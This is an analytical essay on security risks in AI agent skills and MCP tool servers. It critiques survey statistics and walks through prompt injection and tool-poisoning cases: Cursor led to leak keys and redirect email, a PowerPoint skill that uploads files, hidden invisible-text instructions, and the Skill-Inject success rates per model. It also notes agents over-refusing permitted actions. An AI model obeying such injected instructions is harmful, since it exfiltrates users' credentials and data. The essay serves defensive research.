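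The estimate depends heavily on specificity, so that agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If specificity were 90% instead of 94.2%, the estimate would drop to 22%. The researchers give an interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, which again appears to use 200 as the base throughout. Using 63 vulnerable and 137 other skills as the bases widens the interval to about 21.5% to 31.4%.

The formula also assumes that SkillScan performs as well on the full collection as it did on the 200 skills, but the prompt injection figures are a good reason to doubt this.

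### The missing prompt injections

The labellers found prompt injection in 37 of the 200 validation skills, or 18.5%. SkillScan flagged it in 0.7% of the full collection. At that rate, a random sample of 200 would contain one or two cases.

The researchers say they deliberately included extra flagged skills in the validation sample. This explains very little, because prompt injection accounts for only 2.6% of flagged skills, so one would expect about two cases among the 63 vulnerable skills in the sample.

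Poor detection does not explain the gap either. In the validation sample, SkillScan caught 29 of the 37 prompt injection cases. To correct for the sample's surplus of vulnerable skills, the researchers count each one as 0.83 of a skill. With that weight and the same detection rate, SkillScan should have flagged prompt injection in roughly 3,700 skills across the full collection, but it flagged 209.

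The team may have sought out prompt injection when choosing the validation skills. They say they did so for the separate sample of 1,218, but do not say so for this one. The 37 cases would equal 18% of all the injections SkillScan found in the full collection, a large share for skills collected in the final week. The scanner may also have run differently on the full collection. The published figures do not show whether either explanation is right.

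In the validation sample, 59% of the vulnerable skills involved prompt injection. The 82.5% recall, which is also used in the Rogan–Gladen formula, was therefore measured on a very different mix of weaknesses from the one SkillScan reported in the full collection. The 0.7% is only the rate at which SkillScan reported prompt injection, and the true rate could be much higher.

The survey found injection to be the least prevalent class of vulnerability, with exfiltration flagged about twenty times as often. Li and colleagues, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, wrongly cite it as finding injection the most prevalent. They also write that it scanned 42,447 skills, which is the number collected before filtering.

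### Scripts, security tools and deleted skills

SkillScan flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those with instructions only, so a skill with scripts was about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged (40.6/24.2). In the abstract, the researchers describe it as "2.12× more likely", a common mistake that treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The odds are the flagged share divided by the unflagged share, which is about 0.68 for skills with scripts (0.406/0.594) and 0.32 for the rest (0.242/0.758), giving a ratio of roughly 2.1. Part of the difference in flagging rates may be because scripts give the scanner more to search, since most of the fourteen patterns concern code.

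The same table compares three other pairs of groups, and these have a more basic problem.

| Factor | Flagged, with the factor | Flagged, without it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 lines | 44.5% | 27.3% |
| Five or more outside dependencies | 47.9% | 36.8% |
| Updated in the past 90 days | 41.4% | 43.7% |

The overall rate must lie between the two rates in each row, but 26.1% is below all six, so these rows cannot describe the 31,132 skills, despite the table's label. The first two rows could describe the sample of 1,218, where the overall rate was 38.7%. The row on updates does not fit even that sample, unless the team had no dates for some of the skills. The researchers conclude from this row that a recently updated skill is no safer than a neglected one, which may be true, but it is unclear which skills the evidence comes from.

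Security tools can match the patterns even when they work as advertised, because a skill for penetration testing has to look for passwords and sensitive files. In the sample of 1,218, SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the 89 security skills. The team reviewed the 60 flagged skills and judged that about two-thirds were behaving legitimately, which lowers the category's rate to 21.4%. They describe this as "still above the ecosystem average", but it is below the overall rate of 26.1%.

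Excluding security skills still leaves the survey's headline figure at 24.8%. But other kinds of skill also match the patterns for legitimate reasons, and the team did not review those categories in the same way. System administration skills, which have a rate of 54.5%, often need administrator rights, and skills that connect to an online service usually need a key. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), written by the maintainers of a library for researchers, reports that a skill that reads its own access key and calls its own service systematically sets off a scanner's exfiltration rules. The same behaviour could match both environment variable harvesting and external transmission in the survey's taxonomy.

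The 7,353 skills that disappeared before the analysis also add uncertainty. The rate for the combined collection would be about 21% if none of them was vulnerable and about 40% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, and some of the missing skills were probably duplicates, but this range is much wider than the 23% to 30% that the researchers give.

### The pilot run and the comparison with code scanners

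The team ran 25 flagged skills in isolated containers, recording network traffic and file access, to check whether they did what SkillScan predicted. All 25 had a High rating, a confidence of at least 0.85 and clear signs of exfiltration or credential access. Eighteen (72%) behaved as predicted, four gave unclear results, and three were false positives, all security tools.

Because there are so few skills, the 95% interval is wide, from about 52% to 86%, and it applies only to the cases that SkillScan rated with the highest confidence. The researchers call the behaviour of the 18 skills malicious, but they tested for whether a skill read credentials or contacted a flagged address, which a legitimate skill might also do.

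In another test, the team gave 100 skills, half of them vulnerable, to SkillScan and three ordinary code scanners.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Recall on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 91.2% | 58.0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 87.4% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Snyk Code | 84.8% | 68.0% | 0% |
| SkillScan | 86.0% | 82.0% | 78.6% |

The zeros are believable, since these tools analyse program code and the injections are in prose. The precision figures are harder to accept. Bandit's recall means it found 29 of the 50 vulnerable skills. Two false alarms would give a precision of 93.5% and three would give 90.6%, so the reported 91.2% is impossible. The other three scanners' figures have the same problem. The team may have calculated precision from individual findings instead of skills, but they do not say so.

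Both tests also conflict with other parts of the paper. In the ethics section, the team says it did not run potentially malicious skills, and in the discussion of limitations it leaves running them to future work. That discussion also lists the comparison with code scanners as future work, apart from an informal trial of Bandit on 50 skills. Most likely, the team added the tests late and did not update the rest of the paper, but until it clarifies this, neither test is strong evidence.

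The labelled data would resolve many of these discrepancies. The team wrote that they were releasing it, but Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that they looked for the dataset and could not find it.

### What other scanners count

Other scanners give very different totals. On the marketplace skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 27.3% depending on the tool. Of the 27,111 skills that five tools all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool, but only 33 by all five. Koc and colleagues found much the same on ClawHub, where a single scanner was responsible for 81.9% of the flagged skills.

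Some of this disagreement arises because the tools detect different things. Koc and colleagues compared NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which reuses the fourteen patterns, with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub's automated review classified as suspicious, but only 6.8% of those it classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious group. A scanner built on the fourteen patterns can therefore flag many skills and still miss most of those with known malware in their files.

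A scanner's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined, as results on SkillTrustBench show. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduced this benchmark, which has 5,520 test cases. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that SkillSpector wrongly flagged 42.4% of the benchmark's likely-benign skills and that another tool, Skill Scanner, wrongly flagged 84.0%. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports a rate of 43% to 54% for scanners that rely on language models or agents. SkillScan's equivalent rate in its own validation was 5.8%.

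These rates are not directly comparable, because a skill can have a weakness without being malicious. The *SkillSecurer* team ran their own scanner on 130 likely-benign skills. Human reviewers confirmed 74 of its 87 findings as real weaknesses and saw no sign of malice in any of them. Liu and colleagues would count all 74 as correct, even though they would be false alarms in a search for malware.

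Holzbauer and colleagues applied the stricter standard to 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, using a language model to check each skill against the software project around it. The skill belonged to a project that itself looked suspicious in only 15 cases (0.52%). This is strong evidence that most alarms do not indicate malware, but weaker evidence that the skills are safe, because the model read only short extracts from each project and an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

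A third standard is whether an outsider could exploit the weakness. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* to accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, checking every alarm from their main detectors by hand. Their code scanner flagged 848 skills for passing an agent's input to a dangerous command, and they confirmed 315 (37.1%). Another detector flagged 433 skills for printing credentials where the model could read them, but only 22 (5.1%) printed a real secret. The rest mostly printed things like a variable's name or a masked value.

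Their results for dependencies show the widest gap between presence and exploitability. Of the 1,555 skills that relied on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability, only 47 (3.0%) allowed an agent's input to reach the vulnerable function. That figure leaves out the risk that a later version of a package is malicious, but it suggests that the number of skills with poor dependency practices is a weak indicator of how many an attacker could exploit today.

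## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in skill files and tool descriptions

A prompt injection may be a single sentence that reads like any other line of guidance, so a scanner can easily miss it. A model following the skill can miss it too, because nothing in the file marks which sentences serve an attacker rather than the user.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website looks up customers by pasting whatever surname a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as a value no matter what it contains.

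David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model receives instructions and data together as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data, or train the model to give that part less authority. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees protection, and David C thinks such a guarantee may never exist. The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually fix such a program, but a model is "inherently confusable", so they should concentrate on limiting what it can do when an attack succeeds.

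The danger of the missing boundary depends on where the hostile text comes from. In indirect injection, a legitimate extension fetches it. For instance, a skill for sorting bug reports might open a report that contains an attacker's instructions for the agent. A defender at least knows which text to distrust, and Li and colleagues judge that cleaning all fetched content before the model reads it would reduce the risk with manageable overhead. In direct injection, the attacker writes the instructions into the skill itself, which consists entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

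The usual defences cannot separate a malicious instruction from a skill file's legitimate ones. A filter that looks for instructions inside data would flag every skill, as Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) point out in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. Training a model to rank trusted text above untrusted text does not help either, because the model already treats SKILL.md as trusted. In a stricter approach, the agent plans its steps from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted, so that nothing it reads later can add a step. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) object in *Skill-Inject* that this assumes the request determines the steps, when people install skills to supply steps they have not spelled out.

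Direct injection is comparable to a malicious software package, not to SQL injection. Like a skill file, a package consists entirely of instructions, and nobody expects a computer to separate the good ones from the bad. Defenders inspect the package, check who published it and restrict what it can access. They can do the same with skills, but inspection works less well. An analyser can trace which functions a program calls, but the effect of a sentence depends on the model, the user's request and the rest of the context.

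### Tool poisoning in MCP servers

The problem appeared in tool descriptions before skills existed. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* named harmful instructions in an MCP tool's description "tool poisoning". The company, which develops security software for agents, tested the attack on the coding agent Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The model followed instructions in the tool's description to read the user's private login key and a file of credentials for other servers, and to pass both to the tool as extra input.

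Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of the input that left out the key, so the user approved what looked like an addition. MCP requires consent before each tool call, but this offers little protection if the client program hides what the call contains.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one. The malicious tool's description contained false rules about the email tool, and Cursor sent every message to the attacker's address even when the user had named another recipient. The attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, because the descriptions from all connected servers enter the same context, and text from one server can change how the model uses another's tools. Running the malicious server in a sealed container would not have prevented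 this, because the harm came from the description and the trusted server sent the emails.

Invariant Labs proposed that clients show users the full tool descriptions, pin each server's version and check that its descriptions have not changed, and control the flow of data between servers. It recommended its own product for controlling data flow. Pinning the version prevents a later substitution but not a description that was malicious from the start. Showing the full descriptions helps only users who read them, and a user with a dozen connected servers would have a lot to read.

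Invariant Labs classed tool poisoning as a special form of indirect injection. Under the distinction Li and colleagues draw for skills, it is direct, because the text arrives with the extension. The label affects the choice of defence, because cleaning fetched web pages would not remove instructions hidden in a tool description.

The Cursor experiments showed that the attack was possible in one client but did not measure how often it worked. *MCPTox* (2025) tested tool poisoning with the tools of 45 real MCP servers, and the attacks succeeded over 72% of the time against the most susceptible agent. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source servers with a general code analyser and a scanner made for MCP. They reported tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 104 servers, and more conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Only three of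 the eight kinds of vulnerability they identified overlap with those of traditional software.

The 5.5% figure is better evidence that instructions aimed at the model are common in tool descriptions than that one server in eighteen is hostile. A developer who wants a tool to work properly may well use its description to tell the model to call it first or to ignore an alternative, and a scanner could easily mistake that for manipulation.

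### The first demonstration on skill files

On 24 October 2025, within weeks of the release of the skills format, Schmotz and colleagues published an attack on it. They took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

When Claude Code requested permission to run commands, the researchers chose the option that stops it from asking again. Editing a slide and uploading the file both involved running Python commands, so this approval usually covered both. Claude's closing summary described the upload as a backup. This is an example of the consent gap, because the user approved a kind of command to get a slide changed, and that approval also allowed the file to be sent to a stranger.

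The same skill failed in Claude's web version, which allowed outgoing traffic only to sites that distribute software packages. The researchers then got Claude to include in its answer a link containing a password from the presentation. The injection still worked, but because of the network restriction, the password would have leaked only if the user opened the link, rather than automatically. David C recommends aiming for this kind of reduction in harm.

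The attack works only if the user doesn't read the skill or object to standing approvals. Many users do neither, but the paper gives no success rates and tested only Anthropic's products.

### Skill-Inject

*Skill-Inject*, published four months later, measured how often agents follow such hidden instructions. It shares authors with both earlier accounts, including Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the tool-poisoning notice. The benchmark places injections in 23 otherwise legitimate skills for jobs such as document processing, payments and healthcare. It gives an agent an ordinary task that calls for the skill, and records whether the agent does the task and whether it carries out the injection. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, running models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

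"Obvious" injections are instructions to do things no agent should do, such as deleting the whole file system, encrypting files for ransom or sending phishing emails to all of the user's contacts. "Contextual" injections are instructions to do things that may or may not be acceptable, such as copying finished files to a server. For each contextual injection, the researchers wrote one policy that permits the action and another that forbids it. They tested the agent with one policy, the other, or neither in its system prompt.

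The table gives the results for obvious injections. For the last column, the researchers tried each injection at five positions in the skill file and counted it as successful if it worked at least once.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
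| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of injections and different judging models, which is how Haiku's rate could fall slightly with more attempts. The paper also describes 76 pairings of an obvious injection with a task, but its single-attempt results cover 82. With 82 cases, a rate near 43% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so only large differences between models mean much. The observed differences are large, and they do not follow general ability, since the smallest of the three Claude models resisted best.

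When no policy applied, contextual injections succeeded in 41.0% of cases with Haiku 4.5 and 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are a weaker measure of security than they appear, because an agent that makes a backup nobody has forbidden may be doing what the company wants, so tests with policies are fairer. The next table averages three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Opus 4.5) and compares an injection only in the skill's body with one that the attacker also supports with a sentence in the skill's description.

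| Policy in the system prompt | Injection in the body only | Body and description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action permitted | 43.1% | 50.1% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |

An agent that understood authorisation would perform every permitted action and no forbidden ones. These agents performed 43.1% of the permitted actions and 26.1% of the forbidden ones, a difference of only 17 percentage points. Part of the problem is excessive suspicion, since some models became less willing to act when told that the action was allowed. Making models more cautious would therefore reduce permitted actions as well as forbidden ones.

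### Why the description matters before anyone uses the skill

The right-hand column shows how much an attacker gains by altering the description. Forbidding the action cut the rate of injections carried out by about 21 points, whether or not the description had been altered. But with both a prohibition and an altered description, the agent still carried out 43.7% of the injections, close to the 46.8% with neither. (The paper's text gives the description's average effect as 10.6 points, but its table gives 14.1, which matches the rows.) Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description presents the harmful action as part of the skill's normal behaviour before the model processes the warning.

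The system prompt includes the description of every installed skill, so text in a description can influence the agent even during unrelated tasks. Li and colleagues observe that reviewers who follow the normal habit of skimming the header and studying the body are therefore concentrating on the less consequential part.

*Skill-Inject* tested descriptions only in combination with the body, so it does not show how effective a description is by itself. In the 2025 demonstration, the attack worked from either the description or the body. A marketplace could reasonably limit descriptions to a plain statement of purpose and reject any that give orders. This would be much easier to enforce than a rule about the body, but it would not stop developers from writing descriptions that get their skill chosen too often, since a description is supposed to say when to use the skill.

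### Screening skills with another model

Many defences use a second model to read a skill before anyone installs it. In *Skill-Inject*, the screening models recommended 88% to 99% of clean skills and spotted most of the injected ones. They did worse at judging context, since most still rejected skills even when a policy permitted the suspicious action.

The result for clean skills is less encouraging in a marketplace, where few skills are malicious. In the larger study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 0.16% of skills proved malicious, or 16 in every 10,000. A screening model that rejects just 1% of clean skills would reject about 100 of them, so at least six in seven rejections would be mistakes even if it caught every malicious skill. Screening by model is still better than fixed rules, which found only 21% to 35% of attacks in one benchmark that *SkillSecurer* summarises, but somebody has to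 review the rejections.

A screening model also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can target that model as well as the agent. The security firm Trail of Bits got a malicious skill past both of the OpenClaw marketplace's checks, one of which used a model, on its first attempt (*The sorry state of skill distribution*, 2026).

Agents carried out 71.8% of contextual injections when the harmful part was in a script and 53.8% when it was in the text. For obvious injections, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. (The paper also mentions an average increase of over 30 points, which these figures rule out.) In many cases the agent had run the script without reading it. Screening only SKILL.md would therefore miss the form of attack that worked best.

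*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) proposes moving the check to the moment of use, with a guard called SkillSonar. The guard is itself a skill, so it can work in both Claude Code and OpenClaw without changes to either. But its instructions reach the model through the same channel as the attacker's, so the design relies on the model giving priority to the guard's instructions, which *Skill-Inject* found models do unreliably.

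Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, giving each only the access it needs and requiring separate authorisation for actions that affect the outside world. David C passes on a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This is sensible for email, since a stranger's message should not be able to trigger a bank transfer. Applied strictly to skills, however, the rule would prevent a stranger's PDF skill from opening the user's PDFs. A workable version must let the user grant specific access, which brings back the consent gap unless the requests are narrow enough to understand.

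### Newer models and stronger attacks

All the models tested in *Skill-Inject* now have successors, and the newer evidence is mixed. *SkillSecurer* (September 2026) summarises a study in which skill injections succeeded in 34% to 57% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also describes an attack method called POISE, which succeeded in 89% of cases against GPT-5.2 in Codex on 25 tasks from *Skill-Inject*. The benchmark's own obvious injections had succeeded against that model only 18.3% of the time. The tasks differed, so the two rates don't measure how much better POISE is. But *Skill-Inject* had warned that injections adapted to a particular model and task might succeed much more often than its own, so a low success rate for a fixed set of simple injections is weak evidence that a model is safe.

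For indirect injection, *INFUSE* (2026) found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust. GPT-5 followed the injected instructions in 26.3% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer small models, followed them in 41.9%. An injection can also disrupt the user's task when the agent does not follow it. Claude Haiku 4.5 again did well, following the injected instructions in 8.4% of cases, but its score on the user's task dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% when an injection was present.

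*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injections in documents for compliance work, reports the most encouraging results. The injections succeeded in an average of 10.7% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o. Four types of injection, including exfiltration, had success rates between 0% and 5% against Sonnet 5. These rates are all below the average, so at least one other type must have succeeded considerably more often. Resistance to injections in documents may also not transfer to skills, because a model can learn to ignore instructions in documents, but skills are meant to contain instructions for it to follow.

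### Text that the model reads and the reviewer does not

An injection in plain sight can fool even a careful reader by looking like good practice. Many others work because the model receives something different from what a person sees. The code review assistant in Liu and colleagues' survey used HTML comments. In the Cursor experiments, the client's interface hid the relevant text. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes adding invisible text to a real OpenAI skill, using characters that have no visible shape but that some models, including Gemini, Claude and Grok, are known to interpret as instructions.

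Hidden instructions also occur outside demonstrations. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. Because submissions are not a random sample of what marketplaces list, they are better evidence of what attackers do than of how often they do it.

Hidden text is one of the easier parts of the problem to address. A marketplace can show reviewers the exact characters the model will receive and reject invisible ones, which few legitimate skills written in English need. Comments are harder to screen because legitimate authors use them too, but reviewers can still assess them if the marketplace makes them visible.

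Malicious instructions are harder to catch when they sit deep in a long file or look legitimate. One of *Skill-Inject*'s examples places a ransomware routine seventh in a list of sensible programming principles and presents it as a data-security procedure. The routine is fully visible, but a reader who stops at item five will miss it. An instruction to back up files to a central server is harder still to catch, because even an attentive reader would need to know who owns the server.

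### Instructions that outlast the skill

Coding agents also take standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which they read at startup. A user might list which tests to run or which folders to leave alone. Any skill that can write to the disk can normally add to these files, and the agent cannot tell the skill's entries from the user's.

Deleting the skill does not delete the entry. The agent will read it at the start of the next session, and it will influence tasks for which the agent would never have opened the skill. Li and colleagues therefore treat this as a separate category, persistence, and conclude that removing a malicious skill does not fully clean up after it. Taking down a marketplace listing also leaves behind any text already written to users' machines. In some agents, instructions can also be hidden in memory that lasts across sessions, which the security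 company Snyk includes among the things an OpenClaw skill can reach.

None of the seven incidents that Li and colleagues analyse involved a poisoned instruction file, so the concern is based more on how agents work than on recorded harm. A survey using the fourteen patterns would at best classify such a skill by the wording of its instructions, and would miss that those instructions remain after the skill is removed.

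Unlike direct injection, this weakness has fairly good remedies that need no change to the skill format. An agent can store a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, and warn the user when the file has changed. It can also keep the file read-only and ask before any edit. Li and colleagues expect little disruption because few skills have a good reason to alter these files. The request for approval would have to show the new text in full and be separate from general permission to edit files. Otherwise an earlier "don't ask again" could apply to the edit, as it did to the upload in the PowerPoint demonstration.

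## Data exfiltration: credentials and code sent out by extensions

Data exfiltration can include both a spy copying a company's email and a developer forgetting to delete a line that prints a password. Telling such cases apart requires knowing what data left (the target), how it left (the channel) and whether anyone meant it to leave (the intent).

The target may be credentials, environment variables, source code or the user's conversation with the agent. The clean-up depends largely on the target, since an owner can cancel a stolen key but cannot recall leaked code. The channel may be a script's own network call, a tool the agent already uses, or text that ends up in a log or the conversation, and it determines where a defender could notice the leak. Intent determines how a marketplace should treat the extension's author. Patterns E1 to E4 in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy mix targets with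 channels and do not record intent.

### One added line in an email tool

In September 2025, someone published an MCP server on npm called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, found that the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's own server from GitHub and released it under the same name. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm, so anyone looking there would have found only the imitation.

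From version 1.0.16, an added line in postmark-mcp put an outsider's address in the blind-copy field of outgoing messages. The agent supplied the recipient, subject and text, the server added the hidden recipient, and Postmark delivered both copies. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code. Neither the agent nor the user would notice the extra copy, because the tool's declared inputs do not include a blind-copy field, and both its log and its reply to the agent name only the visible recipient. The attack involved no prompt injection, and the model did what the user asked.

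Koi wrote that the server copied every email. In the version that Snyk published, the added line appears in the function for ordinary messages but not in the one for messages built from templates, so some users may have had only some of their emails copied.

The package was legitimate for only about two days, although Koi also presents the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. Snyk's timeline dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, so a company that refused to install any package less than two weeks old would have avoided it. That rule would not protect a company from a tool that behaved well for a year first.

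The damage is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending a combined 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. It calls this guesswork. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, but downloads are a poor count of organisations because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Koi did not identify any victims. The publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies already installed would keep sending out users' email until the users removed them.

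Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) classifies the case as CWE-506 (embedded malicious code) and lists no CVE number. Under the fourteen patterns, it would probably count as E1 (external transmission), which is rated only Medium.

### A whole codebase in four interactions

The theft in postmark-mcp depended on hostile code, but in February 2026 the security company Mitiga showed that a skill's instructions could be enough to steal data. Mitiga's *007* describes a skill for writing software tests, which the researchers loaded into Cursor. Cursor did not fully comply on the first run, so they revised the skill, with Cursor's help, to need less input from the user. The agent then wrote tests that the researchers thought looked excellent, but it also copied the entire project to a public GitHub repository that stood in for an attacker's, because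 the skill presented this as part of finishing the job.

The attack targeted source code and used Git as the channel, a tool coding agents run routinely. It contained no malicious scripts for a scanner to detect.

The user had to interact with the agent only four times. Mitiga does not say what the agent asked each time, so it is unclear whether a careful user could have stopped the upload. Mitiga also claims in its summary that there were "no prompts", which seems to contradict the four interactions.

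Mitiga also reports that a file called skill-audit.log was empty after two runs, but does not explain what Cursor is supposed to record there. The upload did leave visible traces on GitHub, where it created a new branch and an open pull request under the name Cursor Agent. Mitiga argues more convincingly that agents now write so much code that one more upload under that name is unlikely to attract attention.

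Li and colleagues include the test among their seven incidents and write that Mitiga published the skill on skills.sh with inflated ratings. Mitiga's own account describes the listing and fake ratings as a way an attacker might spread such a skill. The test therefore shows that the theft was possible in one agent, but not that any developer was tricked.

Evidence of real attempts is better for attacks that target the conversation. Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) reports a scan of over 50,000 instruction files, mostly from public repositories, which found one that told the agent to capture a developer's prompts and send them to an outsider. Mitiga's *PromptLogger* later described six cases from public repositories, some of which also took the model's responses and access tokens. Prompts are valuable because developers paste code, passwords and unreleased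 plans into them. Mitiga did not measure how many developers lost data this way.

### What 17,022 skills leaked

Most leaks seem to be accidents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on skillsmp.com as of 12 February 2026 and narrowed it down in four steps:

1. A keyword search for things like key prefixes and the names of secret variables left 8,679 of the 17,022 skills.
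2. Text rules and an analysis of the code's structure left 3,156. In these, for example, the instructions mentioned a credential near a word like "send", or the code passed one to a function that prints, saves or transmits data.
3. The team ran each of the 3,156 with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, which carried markers so that any leak could be traced to its skill. Each skill had three runs on an ordinary task and three in which it processed content containing a hostile request. In 1,427 cases the team saw something suspicious.
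4. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what it was supposed to do. They judged 907 benign, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious, with an average kappa of 0.88 between pairs of reviewers.

The 520 skills in the last two groups make up 3.1% of the sample. Carelessness accounts for 84.0% of these skills and 80.3% of the 1,708 separate issues in them. The researchers sorted the issues into ten patterns.

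| Intent | Pattern | What it covers | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Information exposure | Credentials in logs, debugging output or a service's replies | 1,007 |
| Accidental | Hard-coded credentials | Keys and passwords written into published files | 249 |
| Accidental | Insecure storage | Credentials passed in command lines or web addresses | 110 |
| Accidental | Artifact leakage | Credentials left in temporary files or command histories | 5 |
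| Malicious | Remote exploitation | Back doors that let an attacker control the machine | 176 |
| Malicious | Defence evasion | Disguised code | 116 |
| Malicious | Credential compromise | Theft of keys, or tricking users into revealing them | 28 |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | Recording keystrokes, or sending data to an attacker's address | 12 |
| Malicious | Resource hijacking | Cryptocurrency mining | 4 |
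| Malicious | Persistence | Keeping an attacker's access open | 1 |

Only 40 of the 337 issues in the malicious half of the table fall under the two patterns directly about theft. The others include cryptocurrency mining, which need not leak anything. Just 12 issues here are labeled "data exfiltration", although it was the largest category in Liu and colleagues' survey.

Information exposure makes up 73.5% of the accidental issues and 59.0% of all issues. Developers often print a value while testing a script and forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program the value appears on the user's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the output goes into the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed the tokens that give access to the user's account. Printing a credential this way is a serious exposure even before anyone steals it, because it may be saved with the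 conversation, and hostile text that the agent reads later could get the model to pass it on.

The accidental share also depends on what counts as the author's mistake. Of the 437 skills classed as careless, 237 met the researchers' threshold for a leak only when they processed hostile content. Blaming the author for these is debatable, because whether an agent follows instructions in a hostile web page depends heavily on the model. The other 200, or 38% of all affected skills, leaked consistently in ordinary use. The paper also says that 466 of the 520 affected skills leaked during "normal execution", but by its own classification at most 283 did so in two or more of the three ordinary runs.

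Hard-coded credentials usually harm the skill's own author, because anyone who downloads the skill can use the author's account. The study found them in 107 skills, including a web-scraping skill that contained someone's login cookies. Deleting a credential from the skill is not enough. The researchers found removed credentials in more than 50 independent copies of repositories, so the author also has to cancel the credential. About 72% of the hard-coding cases had signs of AI assistance in their change histories. The researchers take this as evidence that coding assistants spread bad habits, but they do not report how common such signs are among skills without hard-coded credentials.

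Other counts of careless skills vary widely. Snyk scanned the 3,984 skills then on ClawHub and found that 283 (7.1%) told agents to handle secrets in ways that exposed them in the model's context or in logs. Li, Guo and colleagues confirmed by hand that 22 ClawHub skills, about one in 2,200, printed a real secret. Chen and colleagues found information exposure in 352 skills, about one in 48 of their sample, but their category also includes leaks provoked by hostile content. The 22 skills are a firm minimum for accidental printing of real secrets, while the larger figures are better read as counts of risky handling.

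### Why secret detectors miss these leaks

An ordinary secret detector searches files for text shaped like a key, such as a known prefix followed by a long string of characters. This finds hard-coded credentials but misses a script that prints the user's key, because the script contains only a variable name, and the key is filled in when the user runs it. Recognizing the leak also requires knowing that the agent passes printed output to the model, and nothing in the skill shows this.

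Other leaks are split between the instructions and the code. SKILL.md might tell the agent to ask for the user's key and pass it to a function, which might then send it to an address not listed in SKILL.md. Because the instructions look like normal setup and the function like a normal sign-in, only someone who reads both can see that the key goes to an undisclosed address. Chen and colleagues put 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%) in this group. Another 107 leaked through code alone and 16 through instructions alone.

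The researchers overstate the case when they say that the 397 "can only be detected" by analysing text and code together. Their code analysis had flagged all but 198 of the 3,156 candidates, so it must have flagged at least 322 of the 520 skills that the reviewers confirmed. Code is often enough to raise a suspicion, but reviewers need the text to settle it, because many skills have good reason to send a credential somewhere. The reviewers cleared 907 of the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously because they found that the transfer was both declared and necessary.

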